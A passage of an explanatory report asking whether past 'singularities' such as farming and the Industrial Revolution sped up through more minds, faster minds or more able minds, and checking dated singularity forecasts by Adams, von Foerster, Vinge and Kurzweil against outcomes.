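# Earlier "singularities" in human history, and whether they came from faster invention, faster thinking or better thinking

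## What can accelerate: the number of minds, their speed or their ability

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which change becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Most people who use the term today expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI), with machines designing better machines and each improvement arriving sooner than the last. Other writers argue that the adoption of farming, the invention of writing and the Industrial Revolution were earlier singularities, because nobody could have predicted life after them from the centuries before. Forecasters cite the same transitions when they ask whether AI will cause another such jump.

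Whether earlier "singularities" are good precedents for AI depends on what sped up. A society can produce more inventions per year because more people are working on them, or because those people think faster, think better, or start with better tools and more recorded knowledge. These causes look alike in a dated list of inventions. If farming only increased the number of people inventing things, it is a weak precedent for a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than they do.

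### Two early statements

The oldest remark that writers on the subject usually quote comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people knew.

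Writers often credit the remark to the mathematician John von Neumann, but there is little evidence for his exact words. Stanisław Ulam, who was describing von Neumann's life, reported it in one sentence, in his own phrasing, without dating the conversation or indicating who used the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that he had a deadline and had written the article in haste, though he expected to have time for changes. In the printed version, the sentence follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. It describes a rate of change without giving a cause, and nothing near it concerns thinking machines.

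*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people need make no further inventions after this one, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations of the passage often omit this condition.

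Good's answer to one objection shows which kind of acceleration he had in mind. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. This is a fair point about the number of minds, since a machine as able and as fast as a person adds only one, and people already have a cheap way to do that. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no argument for the factor of two. Twice the money might buy twice as many components, or faster ones, but it is far from obvious that either would make the machine think better rather than just think more.

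The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into the discussion of machine intelligence later, in 1983, and it has since gained several meanings. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, notes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers reserves the word for Good's feedback loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His later answer to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

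Von Neumann's remark, farming and industrialisation all fit the loose sense. They fit Chalmers's sense only if each generation of people made the next one more intelligent, which is an empirical question. Some advocates of the explosion idea reject the historical comparison. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a defence of Good on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reserves the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a coming phase that it treats as qualitatively new, though it grants that the earlier history is worth understanding. It also points out that Good's notion was more about how an explosion begins than how far it goes.

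### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Claims about singularities are usually claims about the shape of a curve, and two shapes need keeping apart.

In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 1,000 years reaches 2 in year 1,000 and 4 in year 2,000. The yearly increases eventually become enormous, but the formula gives a finite value for every date.

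In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks. Suppose that the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250, and so on, each half as long as the one before. The quantity reaches 2 in year 1,000, 4 in year 1,500, 8 in year 1,750 and 16 in year 1,875. By the tenth doubling it stands at 1,024 and the year is 1,998. The doubling times have a finite sum:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000

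Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before the year 2,000. The size in year *t* is 2,000 / (2,000 − *t*), so the curve has no value in year 2,000, where the formula would require dividing by zero. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this family to world population. Since no population becomes infinite, the date is best read as a sign that whatever produces the curve has to change before then.

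Hyperbolic growth comes from a feedback between a quantity's size and its growth rate. In the exponential case the quantity grows by about 0.07 percent a year at every size, while in the hyperbolic case it grows by 0.05 percent a year at size 1, 0.1 percent at size 2 and 0.8 percent at size 16. A population can grow this way if more people have more ideas and more ideas make it possible to feed more people. This doesn't require anyone to think faster or better than their ancestors did, so a hyperbola in the historical data would not be evidence that minds had improved.

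There is also a case between exponential growth and a vertical asymptote, in which growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. For example, the doubling times might be 1,000 years, then 500, 333, 250, 200 and so on, with the nth doubling taking 1,000/n years. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. Ten doublings take 2,929 years and a hundred take 5,187. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes this intermediate kind of growth as important and neglected. It argues that a true vertical asymptote is harder to get than recent models suggest, because the generation time (the calendar time that one round of the feedback loop takes) must fall rapidly towards zero.

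The two series begin similarly, one with 1,000, 500, 250 and the other with 1,000, 500, 333. A historian with only three doubling times, each uncertain by a third, could not tell a curve that ends in year 2,000 from one that never ends.

### Minds, speed, and ideas per hour of thinking

The historical record, so far as it measures invention at all, measures how many useful new ideas a society produced in a stretch of calendar time. This rate of invention is a product:

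rate of invention = number of minds × thinking speed × ideas per hour of thinking

An "hour of thinking" here means the amount of thought an ordinary mind does in an hour, and thinking speed is the number of such hours one mind completes in a year. If 1,000 inventors each do 2,000 hours of thinking a year, and a useful idea takes 100,000 hours, they produce 20 ideas a year. Output would double to 40 if there were 2,000 inventors, if the 1,000 thought twice as fast, or if they needed only 50,000 hours per idea.

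The number of minds here means the number working on invention. It rises when a country frees some of its farm hands to work on inventions, even if its population stays the same. A longer working week for inventors also counts as an increase in this number. A headcount acceleration is a rise in the rate of invention that comes from this source alone. A speed acceleration occurs when each mind does more thinking per calendar hour with its ability unchanged.

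Many different things affect the number of ideas per hour of thinking. Greater ability raises it, and a rise from this source is an intelligence acceleration. Better tools and more stored knowledge also raise it, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. In the online discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post discussed below, a researcher on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) gave an example from his own work. The first experiments, which earned a Nobel Prize, needed a flake of graphene on a support with a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable result required a large pristine sheet, a layer of boron nitride on top, another sheet of graphene on top of that without a short circuit, wires in exact positions, and then the destruction of the support underneath, with every surface left smooth. He had done one of the simple experiments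 himself and could not do one as simple again. This is one person's account of one subfield, but it shows how ideas per hour can fall even as a scientist becomes more skilful and better equipped.

A change in one factor can therefore hide a change in another. If the number of inventors and the hours needed to produce an idea both grow by 2 percent a year, the rate of invention stays flat, and a historian who looks only at that rate will miss both changes. The formula also simplifies by treating the factors as independent, whereas a thousand people may well waste effort on the same idea.

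Shared knowledge is harder to classify. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two six-figure numbers on paper in a few minutes, while a person with an equally good brain in a society without written numerals cannot. It is unclear whether the first person has become more intelligent or is only better equipped.

One reasonable view is that the mind includes its tools. Chalmers mentions, as one path to greater-than-human intelligence, a brain in an ever more sophisticated environment, the two forming an "extended mind" with capacities far beyond those of the bare brain. On that view, a scribe with tablets is a more intelligent system than a storyteller without them, and writing was an intelligence acceleration more or less by definition. But if every useful tool makes its user more intelligent, then every technological transition in history was an intelligence acceleration,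 and no evidence about human minds could show otherwise.

The rest of this report therefore uses the narrower rule. A gain counts as ability if a person keeps it when facing an unfamiliar problem without books, instruments or colleagues. A gain that depends on those aids, or that helps only with the kind of problem for which somebody invented a method, counts as tools and stored knowledge. Long multiplication and libraries both count as stored knowledge. Schooling is a borderline case, since it teaches methods and may also make people better at problems that no teacher prepared them for. How much it does of each can be settled only by measurement. The rule's drawback is that the brain will sometimes get little credit for a transition that changed almost everything people could do. A reader who prefers the extended-mind view can count those cases as gains in ability without changing the facts.

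### The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion

Chalmers drew the same distinction for machines. In addition to Good's argument, he presented one that he called the speed explosion and traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. It starts from the observation that computer processing speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years. If human-level AI systems took over processor design, each faster processor would make the systems running on it work faster, so they would finish the next processor sooner.

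Chalmers quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Two calendar years after AI reaches human level, its speed doubles. The next two years of work then take one calendar year, the next take six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is the series of the previous pages on a smaller scale, and it adds up to four years. (Yudkowsky has since marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses the date he drew from it.)

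In this argument, the same designers run on better hardware but don't become more intelligent. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and he adopts the convention that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. An intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion if each generation designed a more able successor but always took two years to do so.

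Chalmers also thinks that gains in speed and intelligence work well together. He imagines machines that need two years of experienced time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After ten generations, in slightly less than four calendar years, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. If speed stayed fixed, they would need twenty years to reach the same intelligence. Chalmers expects physics to limit the process, but he considers it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

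A footnote in the same article mentions another loop, also from Solomonoff, a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. In this loop, the number of machine minds accelerates.

Good's loop depends on an assumption that the speed argument does not need. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and describes how it might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after. Even if this series continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, so there would be no explosion. This point is still disputed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues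 that the leading philosophical defences rest on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. An intelligence explosion thus depends on how much harder each further step becomes, which is the same "difficulty" as in the last factor of the formula for human invention.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had commented on Chalmers's paper, considered how a pure increase in speed would look from inside and outside. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world on a computer whose hardware becomes twice as fast. If the minds and their world, including its clocks, speed up together, the inhabitants would notice only by looking outside the computer, where everything would seem to have slowed down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it.

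Whether Yudkowsky's series reaches a singularity depends on whose clock measures it. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on by the outside clock, so growth is hyperbolic and the series ends after four years. Every doubling takes two years by the inhabitants' own clock, so they experience ordinary exponential growth with no end point. Historians date events by the outside clock, so if they find that the intervals between inventions shrank, they still have to ask whether the inventors were thinking any faster.

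### Can enough speed stand in for ability?

Chalmers's convention settles the terminology but leaves open whether a sufficiently fast mind could do everything that a more able one can. The usual framing of this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed the human one.

Pablo writes in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, that a speed superintelligence can do "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence* that a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The third form, collective superintelligence, consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system.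 These forms correspond roughly to thinking speed, ability and the number of minds, although a collective can also improve through better organisation without adding minds.

Numbers and speed are poor substitutes for each other. *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter for a reading group and adds comments, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once do only a bit better than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the work. A group needs a task that can be divided, its members must spend time communicating, and it can never produce a single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind. The post infers that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a group at anything. It then raises a possible counterexample, that people in a group have different knowledge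 and approaches, but dismisses it because one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. That answer seems too quick, because the fast mind would have to think of all those approaches itself.

On long stretches of ordinary intellectual work, speed has an obvious value. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom's illustration of a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times it could get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right: an afternoon of four hours becomes four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, and eight hours at a million times normal speed come to some 900 years. (The falling teacup in the same passage, which the fast mind is to watch for several hours, would in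 fact take little more than one from table height.)

A theoretical argument goes further and denies that quality is separate from speed. A person with paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation step by step. If thinking is computation, a slow person could in principle work through every step of a superior mind's thinking, and the superior mind is only quicker. But the person would first need the list of steps. Someone who follows a chess program by hand makes strong moves without being a strong player, because the ability is in the program.

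Good thought that machines had the advantage at chess in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and people in imagination. But he added that much of this imagination can be reduced to routine, and that ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. If so, some of what people call ability is a set of procedures that a fast machine could execute, and the boundary between speed and ability moves whenever somebody discovers another procedure. Good expected computers to have a speed advantage over the brain of perhaps a million times, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of components working at once, because the cortex has some five billion neurons with thousands of connections each. He was not certain, since a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations. *Superintelligence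 5* reports Bostrom's figure of components ten million times faster than neurons, but how much faster a machine thinks with them depends on how many steps it needs for a thought.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019), a lecture by the AI researcher Yorick Wilks at Gresham College in London, contains the most direct argument against speed as a source of greater intelligence. Very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades, he notes, and no one considers them intelligent. Superfast trading programs have made fortunes, but a superfast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up physical tasks, since somebody who could compute statistics about a telephone directory at enormous speed would still turn the pages at the normal rate. Processors became much faster over the history of AI, but in his judgment the field improved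 because of better theories and algorithms and greater capacity.

The calculators show that speed is not sufficient for intelligence, but they show little about Bostrom's case, which starts from a mind that can already do what people do. Wilks's historical argument is stronger, but he weakens it himself when he says that greater capacity made it possible to carry out computations people had only envisaged, and counts deep learning in image recognition among the successes. Capacity here means more computation in the time available. The designers already had the ideas but lacked the means to run them, so more computation did change what the programs could do.

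How well speed can substitute for insight depends on the problem. Consider a search through a series of yes-or-no choices where only one combination works and wrong combinations give no clue about how close they are. Each additional choice doubles the number of combinations. A mind that runs a million times faster can therefore handle about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is about a million. A mind that can see that 20 of the choices do not matter gains as much without any increase in speed, and one that can rule out 40 gains as much as it would from a trillionfold speed-up. Speed is a very poor substitute for insight on a problem like this, but a good one on a long proof that needs only patience or a large body of literature that somebody has to read.

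Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can reach indirectly. The forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But each could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Wilks finds this conclusion odd, and asks why a gain in speed or quality should lead to a leap in the other if the two are independent. One reply, for a fast human-level mind, is that it has time to research how to build a better mind. Chalmers makes a similar point about simulated brains. Simulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, but simulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might develop a more able kind of machine much sooner than people would.

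The reply holds only if the mind could eventually make the discovery. A chimpanzee thinking a million times faster than normal would presumably never arrive at algebra. Humans have already made some progress on designing machine intelligence, so as far as anyone can judge, they meet this condition. The reply also assumes that thinking is the bottleneck in the research.

### A project with 40 days in it

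Something other than thinking often limits the speed of research. Suppose a project needs 30 days of thought and 10 days of waiting for experiments, with no overlap, so it takes 40 days. Faster thinking would not shorten the wait, because cells would divide and metals would corrode at the same rate.

A mind ten times as fast needs 3 days of thought and still waits 10 days. It finishes in 13 days, about 3.1 times sooner. A mind a million times as fast does its thinking in under three seconds and finishes in 10 days. No speed can do better than 4 times, because the waiting alone takes a quarter of the original schedule. (Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, for programs in which only some of the work can go faster.)

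Suppose the mind that thinks ten times faster is also more able, in that it chooses its experiments better and needs only half as many. It thinks for 3 days and waits for 5, so it finishes in 8 days, which is 5 times faster. A mind that was only faster could not finish in 8 days at any speed, because it would still have to wait 10 days for the full set of experiments.

| Mind | Days of thought | Days of waiting | Total days | Times faster |
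|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3.1 |
| A million times as fast | under 3 seconds | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary speed, half the experiments | 30 | 5 | 35 | 1.1 |
| Ten times as fast, half the experiments | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The same skill at choosing experiments helps a mind of ordinary speed very little, saving it 5 days out of 40. It becomes valuable once fast thinking has made waiting the larger part of the job. So the value of either speed or ability depends on the other.

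Adding more minds increases the rate of invention without shortening any single project. Ten ordinary researchers with ten laboratories finish ten projects every 40 days, ten times the rate of one researcher. A mind that thinks ten times faster can also avoid waiting if it has enough laboratories, by starting the next project while the experiments for the last one run. It needs only 3 days of thought per project, so it completes ten times as many projects a year as an ordinary mind that overlaps its projects in the same way. The ceiling of 4 applies to how much sooner a single result can arrive, and may not limit the number of inventions per year.

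The difference between having more minds and having faster or more able ones shows when each project needs the result of the one before. An ordinary researcher takes 400 days to finish a chain of ten such projects. Ten researchers also take 400 days if they cannot divide up the thinking. A mind that thinks ten times as fast takes 130 days, and one that also needs only half as many experiments takes 80. Rounds of machine self-improvement form this kind of chain, because a machine has to exist before it can design its successor.

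## Dated predictions of a singularity and how they turned out

A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a particular date, so anyone who fits one to the historical record makes a forecast that others can check. Writers have made such forecasts for more than a century. Each had to choose something to measure, and it was often not what he believed was speeding up.

### From coal to thought

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest dated predictions of a singularity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict technological change, describes him as an overlooked forerunner of today's believers in a singularity. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to "Thought", which he believed progressed as regularly as a body in motion. By 1909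 he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

To get a date, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He needed this second rule because coal output that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase after it would last about 17 years and the next about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the later phases would last 20 years and about 4.5, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

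The rule cannot describe a real regularity in history, because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, so a period of 300 years gives a result of 17 years. But the same period is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives a result of 60 months, or 5 years.

Both dates have passed without the rate of invention becoming infinite, though Adams never said how one would recognise thought at its limit. He believed that thinking was accelerating, but he measured fuel use, and a country can burn more coal without its people thinking faster or better.

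### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) is much the best forecast to check because it gives its data, equation and margin of error. All three researchers worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. The three researchers thought people might be an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population might therefore cope better with nature than a smaller one, in which case the growth rate would rise with population size.

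In their equation the growth rate is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population and *k* is a constant to be found from the data. Solving it gives

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the calendar year, *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date on which *N* becomes infinite, which the authors called "doomsday". The best fit to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 had *K* = 179 billion, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent on average. Because *k* is so close to 1, the doubling time is always about half the time left until *t*₀, which made it 34 years in 1960.

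The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the authors named Friday, 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) calls the choice of day a joke. In any case, a margin of 5.5 years either way is too wide to identify a specific day.

The values below come from putting the paper's constants into the equation. The real figures are rounded, and the last is the World Bank number that Yakovenko used.

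| Year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

The equation's predictions were slightly too low for thirty years, about 12 percent too high by 2000, and nearly six times the actual figure by 2023.

Critics expected the forecast to fail much sooner. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that events would prove it unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). *Science*, which had published the article, also printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors replied with spirited defences.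 MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter and had to revise it at the last moment when he learned that the letter was a joke.

Dorn was wrong about the timing by about three decades. MacEachern says the equation did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s. *Papers on World Population*, by Umpleby, lists a 1987 update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern puts the turning point at around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, writes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The date passed without incident in November 2026.

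The critics were right that population could not follow the curve to its end. The Week mentions the objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, but the equation's doubling time did not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, so this objection would have allowed the curve another 64 years. Fertility sets a tighter limit. By 2020 the equation required growth of 14 percent a year, which means births had to exceed deaths by one for every seven people alive. Such arguments show that a curve will fail before its end, but not whether it will fail next year or in sixty years.

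The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), says that von Foerster got his analysis right just as it stopped being valid. The world's population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, then fell because death rates could not keep dropping at the same pace and families began having fewer children. But the equation required only 1.5 percent growth in 1960, and the population grew faster than that for years, so it got ahead of the prediction and took decades to fall behind. Checking the equation against the census every ten years would have confirmed it in 1970, 1980 and 1990, long after the growth rate began to fall.

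The fit also pinned down the date less precisely than the margin of 5.5 years suggests, because a later doomsday with a larger *k* produces much the same curve over the years with data. Yakovenko cites Johansen and Sornette, who used population figures up to 2000, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as end dates, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to 1. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit even with a date around 2100 and *k* = 1.17. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300, but that stability depends on holding the shape of the curve fixed.

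With data to 2023, Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 onwards, with an end date of 2030. The data leave this curve after 2000, so he adds a term that turns the infinity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This is a dated forecast in its turn and it may not last long, since some counts already put the population at 8.3 billion in 2026. (Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's series, which runs slightly lower than that of the United Nations.)

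Von Foerster and his colleagues thought population growth was accelerating because larger numbers of people were cooperating. If the larger population also invented more, invention would have sped up because of the number of people.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge dated the singularity without fitting a curve to history. Fisher and Severini write that in 1983 he argued that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the process leading to it, which "cannot yet be predicted". In his 1993 paper for NASA, he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

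The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range is still open. Vinge's forecast will be harder to score than a population forecast, because there is no agreed test for superhuman intelligence and people already disagree about what present systems can do. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on competition, since nobody would want to be second to build such a machine. He expected the ability of machines to accelerate, so his forecast and the history of earlier transitions provide little evidence about each other.

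### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity in about 2045, when human and machine intelligence will merge. He argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over each time, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He extends this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

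A well-known chart in the book plots how long ago each milestone happened on the horizontal axis and how long it took until the next one on the vertical axis. Both scales go up by factors of ten. The points fall near a straight line, from gaps of billions of years in the distant past to gaps of decades in the twentieth century.

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reanalysed a version of the chart for which Kurzweil had named his source, the work of Theodore Modis. He followed a step that the physicist Alexander Panov had taken earlier, and converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. The best fit was

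milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

The pattern is a hyperbola that ends in 2029, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. In Korotayev's analysis, the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation and an exponential curve for 28 percent.

On this curve, the gap to the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. The curve therefore predicts a rate of one milestone every 14 years in 2000 and one every year and a half in 2026, or four or five milestones between those dates. Each should be comparable to earlier entries in the series, which begins with the emergence of our Galaxy. A supporter could name five inventions since 2000, but a sceptic could reply that none of them belongs in the same list as the origin of life. The forecast can't be shown to be wrong without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

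The same difficulty affects the older part of the chart. Modis and other critics have objected that the choice of milestones shapes the curve, and that people divide recent history more finely than remote history. For example, someone might list events from 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, and so on, because fewer records and memories survive from earlier times. Each gap would then be half the time from the earlier event to the present. The list would fit a hyperbola perfectly, and the curve would go to infinity in the year the list was written, so a scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

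The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks. The time from one milestone to the next is part of the time from that milestone to the present, so the two quantities on Kurzweil's axes are not independent. A milestone followed by a gap of a billion years must be at least a billion years old. When the data span ten billion years, even a loose relation will look tight on scales that go up by factors of ten.

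Korotayev would reply that the pattern appears in more than one set of data. Panov had compiled a series from different sources, running from the beginning of life to the information revolution, and it gives an end date of 2027. The population equation gives nearly the same year. Panov's series makes it unlikely that the curve reflects one person's whims, but two modern scholars could share the habit of listing recent events in more detail. Population is better evidence because counting people doesn't require choosing milestones, but the population data stopped following their curve a quarter of a century ago.

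Korotayev reads the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow in the long run, rather than as the start of a take-off. His reading is plausible because a curve that rises steeply and later levels off can look very much like a hyperbola in its first half. Only events after the midpoint can show which curve the milestones follow. Modis had come to a similar view of his own data in *The Limits of Complexity and Change* (2003). The same list has therefore supported both a leap in 2045 and a slowdown from about 2029.

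Kurzweil thinks that intelligence accelerates, first in living things and then in machines. The chart can't confirm this, because it counts events in the same way whether they came from more minds, faster minds, better minds or, like the origin of life, no minds at all.

### Over by 1918, or never yet

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, claims that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he supports it with a checklist. Technology grew exponentially yet unpredictably, and human life changed in a massive and disorienting way. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Huge inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies, came into existence and spread into more and more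 of the world.

Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as calculating constantly, but says they are not intelligent in the way people are. He attributes the acceleration of the nineteenth century to machines and new ways of connecting people, and does not claim that anyone's mind improved.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history offers no example of a true singularity. He classes seven candidates, including writing, printing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, as "phase transitions", rapid changes that people could still govern. Writing took centuries to spread, and industrialisation came in waves limited by politics and resources. He treats the Industrial Revolution as the mechanisation of physical work and AI as the automation of mental work, so on his account the earlier acceleration also came from machines.

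Shalizi and Makrehchi both think that industrialisation transformed society, and both would accept that it took generations. But Shalizi asks whether people beforehand could have foreseen the result, while Makrehchi asks whether institutions eventually caught up. Under one of Makrehchi's tests for AI, the change is continuous if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and a break if it overwhelms them within months. By that test, a transformation that lasted more than a century would almost certainly count as continuous, however strange its outcome.

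His other test, whether simple trends continue to predict what happens, gives a different answer. Yakovenko calculates that if population had stayed on its pre-1700 path, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the real number. By the standard of forecasting, the Industrial Revolution does qualify as a singularity in the loose sense. Once the definitions are settled, Shalizi and Makrehchi are left with a smaller factual question about how far anybody governed industrialisation while it was going on. Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as treating people "like straw dogs", which suggests that he would be less confident about that than Makrehchi.

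### Missed dates as evidence

A missed date is evidence against the curve that produced it, but the mechanism behind the curve may be sound. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks von Foerster's equation may have captured a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which improves survival and so increases the population further. This feedback could not keep growth accelerating forever, but it may have operated for centuries, and that possibility matters for explaining what drove the earlier transitions.

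The forecast was also conditional. The article's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the article called for cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so MacEachern can say that the world did what the article recommended. The warning deserves little credit for this, since the growth rate peaked within a few years of publication. But a forecast that comes with a remedy can fail because people adopt the remedy, and a list of missed dates would count that as an error.

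The economist Javier Birchenall, in the same newspaper report, says von Foerster's mistake was to treat a passing demographic pattern as a universal law. He gives the same warning about AI, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. He thinks it is equally wrong to assume that a decline must continue, and illustrates this with a deliberately silly forecast in which Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 percent a year becomes universal and the planet is empty on 5 May 3108. A steady 0.77 percent decrease would take almost 3,000 years to reduce eight billion people to one, so the date presumably comes from a steeper curve.

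There are too few of these forecasts to give a useful failure rate, and they are not independent. Korotayev and Panov derived their dates from overlapping histories of Earth, and people remember the predictions with the most striking dates. More importantly, none of the forecasters had data on machines that design better machines, because there were none to observe. Adams measured coal, von Foerster counted people and Kurzweil listed milestones. Population growth slowed because families had fewer children, which is no reason to expect machine design to slow. Limits on machine design would have to come from something else, such as the cost of experiments or the difficulty of each further improvement.

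## Population and output since prehistory

Von Foerster and his colleagues had less than two thousand years of population estimates and no account of where inventions come from. Economists later extended the series back a million years, added estimates of output and proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. If they are right, farming and industrialisation were parts of one long acceleration. Their case depends heavily on the early figures, which are poor.

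### Where the figures come from

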